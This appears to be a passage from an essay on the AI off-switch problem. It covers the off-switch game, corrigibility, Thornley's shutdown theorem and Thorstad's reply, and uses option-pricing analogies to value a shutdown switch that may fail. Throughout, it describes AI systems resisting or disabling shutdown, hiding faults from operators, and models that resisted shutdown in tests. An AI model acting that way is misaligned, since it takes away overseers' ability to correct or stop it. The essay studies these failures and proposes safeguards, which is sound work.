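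E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or zero, so its average can't be less than the average of U or zero. The difference between the two sides is an option value. A company gains in the same way when it waits to see whether a project is worth its cost, except that here one party sees the outcome and the other benefits from letting her choose.

The invented AI service from the worked example earned 70 in a good quarter and lost 100 in a bad one. Let U take those two values with equal odds. Acting is worth −15 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting yields 70 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 35, all of it option value. If the action has a 0.9 chance of being good, acting is worth 53 and waiting is worth 63. The difference of 10 comes from avoiding a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, and that avoided loss is the payoff of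 a put option.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from waiting is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Like other options, this one becomes more valuable as uncertainty rises. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean 50, waiting adds about 4 when the standard deviation is 50 and about 20 when it is 100. If the robot is certain about U, waiting adds nothing, because the robot can't learn anything from the person's decision.

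### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. At equal odds, waiting is worth

0.5 × (1 − ε) × 70 − 0.5 × ε × 100 = 35 − 85ε

Waiting for the person's decision is better than switching off as long as the person errs less than about 41 percent of the time. If the action has a 0.9 chance of being good, waiting is worth 63 − 73ε, where ε is the person's error rate. That is more than the 53 from acting only if the person errs less than about 14 percent of the time.

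| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −15 | 35 | 41% |
| 0.59 | 0.3 | 41.3 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 53 | 63 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 1.4% |
| 1.00 | 70 | 70 | 0% |

The system tolerates the most human error when it can hardly decide between acting and switching itself off. When it is almost sure that the action is good, even a small chance of a mistaken shutdown is enough to make it bypass the human. This result is awkward for highly capable systems, which may often have good reason to be confident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between the system's confidence in its own judgment and its confidence in the human's. The system may reason better and process data faster, but the human knows more about what she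 wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human first communicates her preferences. If she is imperfectly rational, the system leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she values.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by giving the person a probability of allowing the action of

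π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a higher β means poorer judgment. If β is 50, the person allows the good action 80 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 22 at equal odds, still well above zero. At a 0.9 chance of a good action it is worth about 49, so the robot would act without waiting.

For a robot whose estimate of U is normally distributed, with average μ and variance σ², they also derive the exact gain from waiting:

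Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises as U rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the value of the person's knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. If she pressed the switch without regard to U, π′ would be zero and the robot would never gain by waiting. Operators can therefore give such a system more reason to accept shutdown by improving their own decisions, for example by making sure the staff in charge of the switch understand what the system is doing.

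Accepting shutdown isn't always right, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. The hard part is building a system that ignores the toddler but still obeys an engineer who disagrees with it.

A designer might try to make the system doubt itself more than the evidence justifies, so that it always waits, but this excess doubt lowers the payoff. If the action really has a 0.9 chance of being good and the person errs 30 percent of the time, a robot that always waits earns about 41 instead of 53. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose AI system does.

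The model also covers only a single decision and assumes the robot can learn about U only from the person. "The Off-Switch Game" points out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, use that source to learn about U, and only then decide whether to act. A system that can search the web or read a company's files has many such sources.

### A system with aims of its own

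The game's result depends on the strong assumption that the robot wants what the person wants and is unsure only about what that is.

Suppose the robot gains an extra 60 from acting, whatever happens to the person, perhaps because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks. For the robot, the good outcome is now worth 130 and the bad one −40. If the action has a 0.9 chance of being good, the robot waits only if the person errs less than about 3 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent without the extra gain. If the extra gain is more than 100, even the bad outcome benefits the robot. A veto could then only leave it worse off, so it never waits, however good the person's judgment is.

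An operator can't determine the size of that extra gain from the system's behavior, because a system with a small private gain behaves exactly like one with none whenever the person's judgment is reliable enough.

### Corrigibility and Thornley's theorem

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied the problem without assuming that the system shares its programmers' goals. They called a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), lists their other requirements: the system should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

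Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a system's goals so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was a system indifferent to being switched off. For example, if a system expects to gain 53 by running, a designer could also credit it with 53 whenever someone switches it off. The system would then have no reason to block the switch, but also no reason to protect it, so it wouldn't repair a broken switch if doing so took any effort. A system that is unsure what people want, as in the off-switch game, does have a reason to keep the switch working.

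Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, published a more general result in 2024. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He assumes that:

- its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
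- if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- it favors a higher chance of an outcome it prefers;
- moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent about makes no difference to it;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices and working backward, as in the valuation of the three-quarter deployment;
- it doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

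Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

Even a slight preference about being shut down can lead an agent to try to prevent or cause it. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 if it keeps running and 9 if someone presses the shutdown button. The chance of a press is 30 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. Leaving the button alone is then worth 9.7, trying to prevent a press is worth 9.9 and trying to cause one is worth 9.1, so the agent tries to prevent it. If the two values were swapped, the agent would try to cause its own shutdown. An operator wants neither, because an agent that shuts itself down can end a profitable service.

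Under these conditions, an agent will reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two results. This indifference is hard to combine with competence, because an agent that is good at pursuing goals will usually achieve more by continuing to run. Given the theorem, a designer could either remove the agent's preferences between running longer and stopping sooner, or drop the last assumption by making the agent care about not interfering.

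Thornley's theorem is compatible with the off-switch game because the two model the button differently. In Thornley's model, the chance of a press depends only on what the agent does. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a press is evidence about U. If a random event replaces the person in that game, the robot also never does better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two choices. With a 90 percent chance that the action is good and a random 30 percent chance of a press, waiting is worth about 37 and acting is worth 53. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a system assists a person, and notes that the standard version leaves out the choice to defer. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a real system would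 learn from a shutdown request and whether it would care about what it learned.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad thinks the case for expecting an AI system to resist shutdown is weaker than many people assume. Some arguments that AI could destroy humanity use the claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that will shut down on request, and won't try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that none of the usual arguments for this claim establishes it without substantial extra assumptions.

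He objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the shutdown request. When a person asks a system to stop, the system learns that someone has seen a danger. Suppose it believes that running has a 0.9 chance of gaining 70 and a 0.1 chance of losing 100, and that people ask for a shutdown in 90 percent of bad cases and 10 percent of good ones. After a request, the two cases are equally likely and the expected value of running is −15, so the system should now prefer to stop. It needs less evidence to prefer stopping when the danger is graver. If the system would lose 10,000 in the bad case, and that case had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same request would raise the chance to just under 1 in 100, and the expected value of running would be about −20.

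A system that cares about respecting people's wishes also wouldn't satisfy Thornley's last assumption once someone had made a request. It would distinguish between stopping when asked and interfering after being asked, even if everything that followed were the same. Thorstad compares it to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

Thornley anticipates part of this, arguing that it would be difficult to build agents that always do what we want or to train them to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thorstad answers that a system can fall well short of perfect obedience without being so indifferent to people that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Anyone who expects that much indifference has to argue for it separately.

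He makes a similar objection to Omohundro's argument from self-preservation. Staying on may help with one goal, but a system can have several, and some, such as respect for human preferences, may count against staying on. Many goals would also be much harder to achieve after a catastrophe, so a system that pursued them would have its own reason to avoid one. The argument works only with further assumptions about which goals the system has and how much weight it gives each.

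A third argument concerns situations that a system never encountered in training. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that leads to the best behavior on the training examples. If the system gives enough weight to future rewards, they can turn any set of goals that favors shutdown in a new situation into one that avoids it. They do this by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the system can keep returning to. The chance that the system accepts shutdown is then at most about half, and that chance falls as the number of such states increases.

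Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets of goals are equally likely. Modern systems learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Similarly, a system that has learned to honor some shutdown requests will probably honor others. Thorstad accepts that training may contain too few shutdown requests, but developers could fix this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will behave with the values it has.

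Thorstad accepts that some leading models have resisted shutdown in some test situations, but argues that the tests are few and narrow, that the most comprehensive one involved no significant harm, and that clearer instructions reduced the resistance and sometimes eliminated it.

Thorstad's arguments are convincing against anyone who treats resistance to a catastrophic shutdown as already proven. They are less useful to an operator asking whether its switch will work, because most of the incidents it must plan for are far from catastrophic. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers take substantial steps to prevent it. A shutdown request in a minor incident is also weaker evidence of danger, so it gives the system less reason to change its plan.

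His reply to Thornley, like the off-switch game, depends on the system giving some weight to what people want. In the request example, running was worth −15 after the system updated its beliefs. A system that also had a private gain of 60 from acting would value running at 45 and keep going. Operators are most likely to need the switch when something has gone wrong with the system's aims, which is also when they have the least reason to count on this reply.

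### What the remedies cost

If resistance is a serious possibility, developers may want to train it away even if doing so somewhat reduces performance. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well whether a run lasts two steps or five, but has no preference between the two lengths, so it has no reason to extend its run by avoiding shutdown.

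They score each agent in two ways, as Thorstad explains. If P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, then

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

This is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. Their agents collect coins on a grid, and the second score measures how well they use whatever time they have:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected in runs of length l) / (the most any strategy could collect on average in length l)

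The trained agents come close to the maximum on both. But Thorstad points out that an agent can have a perfect usefulness score and still collect far fewer coins than an ordinary one. Suppose the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 2. An ordinary agent chooses the long run, while a neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the long run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5. The neutral agent's usefulness score would still be perfect because it doesn't compare short runs with long ones.

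Thorstad likens a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you would rather have kept the money whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. It fails because not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly does its best for each length of run but ignores its own influence on how long the run lasts. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

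How much this would matter in a deployed service depends on who controls the length of a run. If the operator decides when the system starts and stops, the system rarely needs to extend its own run, and neutrality may reduce performance only a little. The loss would be larger for an agent that works alone for days and has to keep itself going, for example by saving its work before a server restarts. Thorstad argues more broadly that developers should find out how common resistance is, and what causes it, before they accept a large loss of performance to prevent it. An operator with a valuable switch might reasonably accept some loss before the evidence is complete.

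### Microsoft's draft code

Companies have also begun to publish rules for how their models should respond to a shutdown. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The second rule addresses the concern that an AI system may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that whoever orders the shutdown must be authorized, and that neither users nor the businesses that deploy a model can override this rule.

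This corresponds to the second way to avoid Thornley's theorem. A model that counts interference as a failure is not indifferent to whether it has interfered, so the theorem does not apply to it. Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce such a model, while Thorstad is more hopeful.

The rule also removes the error thresholds of the off-switch game, since the model has to accept shutdown however confident it is and however poor the person's judgment. This can lower the expected payoff when the model's confidence is justified. In an invented example, if an action has a 0.9 chance of being good and the person errs 20 percent of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 48.4, which is 4.6 less than acting. If the model estimates 0.9 but the true chance is 0.5, waiting is worth 18 and acting is worth −15, so waiting is better by 33. With these figures, an unconditional rule is worthwhile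 if the model is overconfident in this way more than about one time in eight.

The theoretical models have only one agent, but a deployed system may hand parts of its work to other AI systems, which could keep running after the first one stops. Gibson reports that the draft also requires these systems to follow safety limits at least as strict as the first system's and to obey shutdown instructions.

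Microsoft and Anthropic differ on whether stopping a system could matter to the system itself. BNN Bloomberg reports that Microsoft's draft calls its AI "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the company is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could develop sentience or moral status. If a system did have interests, the cost of stopping it should include harm to the system as well as refunds and lost customers, but nobody has a method for estimating that harm.

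For now, the code describes what Microsoft intends. The company asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use the revised version to guide the development of its models from 2027. Outside testers can check those models against the written rule, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often a shutdown would work until someone has run the tests.

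## Pricing a switch that may fail

In the worked example, the right to suspend and restart the invented service is worth a hypothetical $31.25 million if every attempt to suspend it succeeds. Some attempts could fail because the AI system resists shutdown or because of an ordinary software fault. Switch reliability is the probability that an attempt works. Since the 1980s, economists have priced options with a similar weakness, that the seller may go bankrupt before paying. That research doesn't deal with AI. Applying it to the invented service is only an illustration, and nobody has tested the method on a real system.

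### What a point of reliability is worth

The service enters a bad state with probability 0.25. From then on it is worth 10 if the operator suspends it at once and −115 if it runs throughout. Suppose an attempt to suspend it works with probability q. If the attempt fails, the operator still pays the suspension cost of 20, perhaps because it has already moved customers elsewhere, and the system runs on. The bad branch is then worth −135. Suppose also that a switch that fails once will fail again the next quarter. Trying to suspend the service is worth

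10q − 135(1 − q) = 145q − 135

The switch adds the difference between this and −115, and only in the quarter of deployments that go bad:

Value of the switch = 0.25 × (145q − 20)

This gives the original 31.25 at q = 1 and about 27.6 at q = 0.9. If q is below about 0.14, the switch is worth nothing because success is too unlikely to justify spending 20 on an attempt.

Each percentage point of reliability is worth about 0.36. Raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent is worth about 3.3 over the three quarters, so the operator shouldn't pay more than that for the drills and extra controls that achieve it. If the bad state caused 1,000 of harm a quarter instead of 200, each point would be worth about 3.4.

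The switch's value also depends on why attempts fail. If failures were random, a second attempt in the third quarter would also have a 90 percent chance of working, and the switch would be worth 28.5 instead of 27.6. But if the first attempt failed because the system had found a way around the switch, a second would fail too.

### One fault that causes the harm and defeats the switch

The formula assumes that the switch is as likely to work in a severe emergency as in a mild one. Suppose instead that in nine out of ten bad states, harm is about 111 a quarter and the switch always works. In the tenth, a fault in the system's aims raises harm to 1,000 a quarter and leads the system to defeat the switch. Average harm is still 200 and average reliability is still 90 percent, so an analyst who knew only the averages would again value the switch at 27.6.

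In the milder kind, a running service loses 11 in the second quarter. In the third it earns 70 if the repair succeeds and loses another 11 if it fails, for an average of about 29. Leaving the service on is therefore worth about 18, while suspending it is worth 10, so the operator leaves it on.

In the severe kind of bad state, the service loses 900 in the second quarter and an average of 415 in the third, a total loss of 1,315. Suspending it would save 1,325, but the attempt fails. The switch is worth nothing because it works only in the other kind of bad state, where it isn't worth using. An operator that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do no better. If it tried to suspend the service in every bad state, it would lower the value of the bad branch by 9.5.

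The analyst's mistake is to multiply two averages. Let B be the gain from a successful suspension, and let W be 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Then

E[WB] = E[W] × E[B] + Cov(W, B)

where E is an average over bad states and Cov, the covariance, is negative when the switch tends to fail in the cases where B is large. Here E[W] is 0.9 and E[B] is 125, so the first term is 112.5. The covariance is −120, which leaves −7.5. Failed attempts cost another 2 on average, and together these make up the 9.5.

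The next table holds average reliability at 90 percent and varies only which cases the failures fall in. It assumes that the operator can recognize severe cases and uses the switch only in those cases.

| Reliability in severe cases | Reliability in milder cases | Average reliability | Value of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 90% | 33.1 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 29.8 |
| 50% | 94% | 90% | 16.3 |
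| 25% | 97% | 90% | 7.9 |
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 0 |

All of the value comes from severe cases, which occur in one deployment in forty. The result of exactly zero depends on the chosen figures. If suspending the service cost 5 instead of 20, it would be worth doing in the milder cases too, and the switch in the last row would be worth 1.5. But using the averages would then give a value of about 31, so the error would be just as large.

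### Options whose seller may default

The buyer of an option from a bank depends on the bank to pay. In 1987, Johnson and Stulz published the first prices for options whose sellers might be unable to pay. *A tractable LIBOR model with default risk* (2012) traces the usual name for these contracts, vulnerable options, to that work. It also separates the risk in an option's underlying asset from the risk that a party to the contract defaults.

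*Pricing the Vulnerable American Options*, a master's project by Yang and Duan (2006), explains how the 1987 model works. In that model, the option is the seller's only debt. If the payoff is larger than the seller's assets when the option falls due, the seller defaults and the buyer takes the assets. For example, if the seller has assets of 60, the buyer receives a payoff of 40 in full but only 60 of a payoff of 100. Default therefore becomes more likely as the option becomes more valuable, even if nothing else goes wrong for the seller. In their own examples, where the seller's other debts equal 90 percent of its assets, Yang and Duan find that the option is worth considerably less than the same option from a safe seller, and that the gap widens as the option gains value.

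The calculation is simple if the seller's default has nothing to do with the option's payoff. Antonelli, Ramponi and Scarlatti (2018), in *CVA and vulnerable options pricing by correlation expansions*, give the loss as

(1 − R) × price without default × probability of default

where R is the share of the option's value that the buyer recovers. With no recovery and a 10 percent chance of default, an option worth 31.25 loses 3.1 and is worth 28.1. The AI switch at 90 percent reliability is worth 0.5 less than this because the operator also pays for failed attempts.

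The simple formula no longer holds when there is wrong-way risk, the risk that a protection fails when it is most needed. Antonelli and colleagues account for this risk by starting from the price without correlation and adding a series of corrections. The covariance is the corresponding correction in the AI example, but it is larger than the amount it corrects.

The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international rules for banks, distinguishes two forms of this risk. General wrong-way risk arises when defaults become more likely as market conditions change, while specific wrong-way risk comes from the nature of the deal. For example, a bank that sells a put option on its own shares owes the most when the shares collapse, which is when it is least able to pay. An AI system creates specific wrong-way risk if the same fault causes harm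 and stops the switch from working. A network failure that made many services misbehave and also cut their operators off from the controls would be closer to the general kind.

Banks met this problem on a large scale in the financial crisis. They had bought insurance on mortgage-backed securities, much of it from specialized bond insurers. Mortgage defaults should have made the insurance more valuable, but they also ruined the insurers. *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a review by the derivatives trade association ISDA, gives the example of a bank that has insured $5 billion of securities. When their value falls to $3 billion, the insurance is worth $2 billion on paper, but the bank may have to write off $1.5 billion of that if the insurer is close to failure. ISDA estimates that twelve large banks wrote off about $54 billion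 in this way from 2007 to 2010, and that four of them accounted for $43 billion.

ISDA adds that the banks would have lost more without the insurance, because the insurers absorbed part of the losses. Likewise, a switch that works in a quarter of severe cases is still worth 7.9 in the example. The more expensive mistake is to take on extra risk in the belief that the protection is complete.

An AI switch differs from a vulnerable option in several ways. A bankrupt seller usually leaves some assets for the buyer, whereas an operator whose switch fails recovers nothing and has spent 20. The standard models also treat the seller and the asset as separate, but in an AI deployment the system that causes the harm may also block the switch. Banks could estimate the chance of an insurer's default partly from the market price of its debt. Hull and White (2012), in *CVA and Wrong-Way Risk*, simulate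 a seller's default rate that rises or falls with market variables. An analyst could similarly let the failure rate of an AI switch rise with harm, but would have no market or accident record from which to estimate how steeply.

### Options that the seller may cancel

A bankrupt seller doesn't choose to default, but an AI system that resists shutdown because stopping would interfere with its task is choosing between actions, at least in the limited sense used in the off-switch game. Kifer (2000) introduced a closer model of this resistance in *Game options*. The buyer of a game option can exercise it at any time, and the seller can cancel it at any time by paying a penalty.

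Let Y be what the buyer would get by exercising now, δ the penalty, and C the expected value of keeping the contract alive. If the seller cancels, it pays Y + δ. At each date the option is worth

min(Y + δ, max(Y, C))

The buyer picks the larger of Y and C, and the seller cancels if the buyer's choice would cost the seller more than Y + δ. Suppose Y is 20, C is 40 and the penalty δ is 5. An ordinary option that the buyer could exercise at any time would be worth 40, but the seller of a game option cancels and pays 25. Kifer notes that game options can therefore sell for less than ordinary ones. Roux (2016) observes that the right to cancel tends to lower costs for both sides in practice.

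Unlike the buyer of a cancellable option, an AI operator gets no discount for the risk that the system will disable the switch, and no payment if it does. A seller who could cancel for free would do so whenever the option had any value, so the option would be worthless from the start. Zero is the worst case for the switch, because it assumes that the seller loses whatever the buyer gains. An AI system may share most of its operator's aims and resist only in a few situations, so the switch may be worth more.

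Developers can try to create a penalty through training. Microsoft's draft code, for example, requires a model to count any violation as a failure. Unlike a contractual penalty, which the seller has to pay, a penalty created in training works only if the finished system gives it enough weight. The seller of a game option also has to cancel openly, whereas a system could interfere with its switch without anyone noticing until the operator tried to use it.

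### When the system hides bad news

The operator in the example learns at the start of the second quarter whether the service is in a bad state. If the system conceals its faults, the operator is less likely to find out. If the operator detects 80 percent of bad states and never notices the rest, a perfectly reliable switch is worth 0.8 × 31.25 = 25, a fifth less than if the operator detected them all.

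If detection and reliability are independent, the chance that the operator detects a problem and the switch then works is the product of the two rates. With 80 percent detection and 90 percent reliability, the switch is worth about 22.1. Another percentage point of detection adds 0.28 and another point of reliability adds 0.29, so an operator has about equal reason to pay for either. An operator that spends everything on the switch and nothing on monitoring is usually making a mistake.

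The two failures are probably connected, however, since a system that resists shutdown has a reason to conceal that it needs to be shut down. Suppose all the systems that would defeat the switch are among those that hide their faults. Then the switch works every time the operator tries it, and it is worth 25 instead of 22.1, because the two failures overlap and fewer cases are lost in total. But the switch's record of never failing is misleading, because it would fail in half of the hidden cases. If the cases where it would fail are also the most harmful, better monitoring alone won't help much, because the operator would discover the danger but be unable to stop it.

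Banks face a milder version of this with clients who disclose little. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) guidelines advise a bank to demand more information about a client as its exposure to that client grows, and not to base decisions only on unverified or verbal information. A client that won't disclose enough should face tighter limits or lose the bank's business. An AI operator could apply the same rule by keeping logs that the system can't edit, rather than relying on the system's own account of what it has done.

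### Reliability that falls over time

A switch that works at launch may work less well later. An operator may give the system more passwords, connect it to more software or let it start copies of itself on other machines, and each of these adds a way around the switch. A replacement model may also be more capable than the one the engineers designed the switch for.

In the mine model, uncertainty gives the owner a reason to wait before stopping, whereas falling reliability is a reason to stop sooner. To compare these effects, suppose the operator receives an unclear warning at the start of the second quarter, when the switch works perfectly, and won't know the true state until the third. If the operator suspends the service now, the last two quarters are worth 10 in the bad state and 40 in the good state, where the false alarm costs 100 of the usual 140. If the operator waits and the switch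 still works next quarter, the two quarters are worth −75 in the bad state and 140 in the good state.

When the warning means a 50 percent chance of a bad state, suspending now is worth 25 and waiting is worth 32.5, so the operator should wait. But if the operator expects the switch's reliability to fall to 50 percent by next quarter, waiting is worth only 20, so the operator should suspend now.

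| Reliability next quarter | Chance of a bad state above which the operator should stop now |
|---|---|
| 100% | 54% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 0% | 44% |

The risk of losing the switch lowers the threshold for shutting down, but not to zero. Even an operator certain to lose its switch next quarter should keep the service running after a warning that meant a 30 percent chance of trouble, because false alarms would cost too much. The threshold would be much lower in the severe case, where the harm is far greater.

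*A Multidimensional Exponential Utility Indifference Pricing Model with Applications to Counterparty Risk* (2011) reports an example in which a vulnerable put option, one whose seller may default, loses value as its term gets longer. A longer term normally gives an option more chances to pay, but it also gives the seller more time to fail, and in that example the second effect is stronger. Earlier work had found that a vulnerable call gained value with time, so this isn't a general rule. According to the Beedie School of Business' *The effect of counterparty credit risk on American options* (2014), Klein and Yang found that the best moment to exercise an option depends on the seller's credit risk, but that exercising early to escape that risk isn't always right. They also criticize banks for managing credit risk separately from the rest of an option's risk. An AI company would make a similar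 mistake if one team decided when to suspend the service without involving the team that knew how reliable the switch was.

### Switches that fail for different reasons

A second switch adds value only when the first one fails. Suppose the first works 90 percent of the time in every bad state, and trying the second costs nothing extra. If the second also works 90 percent of the time, regardless of whether the first works, the two together are 99 percent reliable and the second adds about 3.3. If the second works in only half of the cases where the first fails, it adds 1.8. If the same faults disable both, the second adds nothing, even if each switch passes every test.

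In the example where one fault causes both severe harm and the failure of the switch, a second switch that works in half of the severe cases is worth 16.3. An operator facing that kind of risk should therefore pay far more for a backup that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation than for a better version of its existing switch. If the first switch is a command sent through software that the AI system can edit, a second command of the same kind is a poor backup. Cutting the power to the servers is better because it fails for different reasons, though it doesn't stop copies running elsewhere.

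An operator can also reverse the default, so that the system's permission to run expires unless someone renews it. A broken control then tends to stop the system instead of leaving it on, though the system will occasionally stop unnecessarily. If missed renewals suspended the service by mistake in 1 percent of good deployments, at a cost of 100 each, the average cost would be 0.75. That is much less than 16.3, but the arrangement works only if the system can't renew its own permission.

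Such arrangements have to be in place before trouble starts, as the bond insurers show. According to ISDA, their high credit ratings let them resist posting collateral, money set aside in advance to cover what they might owe. Some agreed to post it only after several downgrades, when a demand for so much cash could bankrupt the company. ISDA recommends posting collateral regularly from the first day, though it concedes that even this might not have prevented the losses. An AI operator that plans to restrict a system's access only after the system starts to misbehave is relying on a similarly late safeguard.

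### Testing the switch early

A drill before launch can find failures while they are cheap to repair. In the basic example, finding and fixing every cause of failure would raise reliability from 90 to 100 percent and add about 3.6 in value. A drill that suspended and restarted the whole service would cost 30 plus lost revenue, so it wouldn't be worth it. A drill on 5 percent of the service might cost about 1.5, if switching costs shrink in proportion, and a drill before any customers arrive would cost even less.

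A few successful drills are weak evidence that the switch is reliable. By the same reasoning as for clean trials, an operator would need 29 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that it works more than 90 percent of the time, and 299 to be equally confident that it works more than 99 percent of the time.

Even 299 successful drills would provide no evidence about severe cases if they all took place in ordinary conditions. The worthless switch in the correlated example would pass them all. ISDA similarly criticizes the banks for not testing harshly enough what would happen if house prices fell across the whole country or if a downgrade set off a demand that the insurer couldn't meet. An AI operator could run harsher tests by trying to stop the system while it has a strong reason to continue, or while experts playing the part of a faulty system try to keep it running. A model that recognizes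 a drill may still behave better than it would in an emergency. Drills of the power supply or of expiring permissions are less affected by this problem because they depend less on how the model behaves.

### Limiting scale until the switch has proved itself

Until the operator has good evidence about severe cases, it can limit its potential loss by deploying at less than full scale. In the correlated example, a severe case with a failed switch costs about 1,300 at full scale. If the operator could survive a loss of at most 200, it should start at about 15 percent of full scale. Banks limit their exposure to each client for the same reason.

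An operator can use such evidence to decide whether to launch at all. If severe harm were 6,000 a quarter instead of 1,000, the deployment would be worth about 159 with a switch that worked in severe cases and −61 without one. An operator that thought the two equally likely would expect about 49 from a full launch. If it could find out first, and launched only if the switch worked, it would expect about 80. Knowing whether the switch works is therefore worth about 31 before launch, nearly as much as the perfect switch in the original example.

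A limit on the number of customers helps only if harm shrinks with the service. Otherwise, as with a small trial, the operator also has to restrict what the system can access. The operator should relax each limit only after the switch has worked under the conditions of the next stage.
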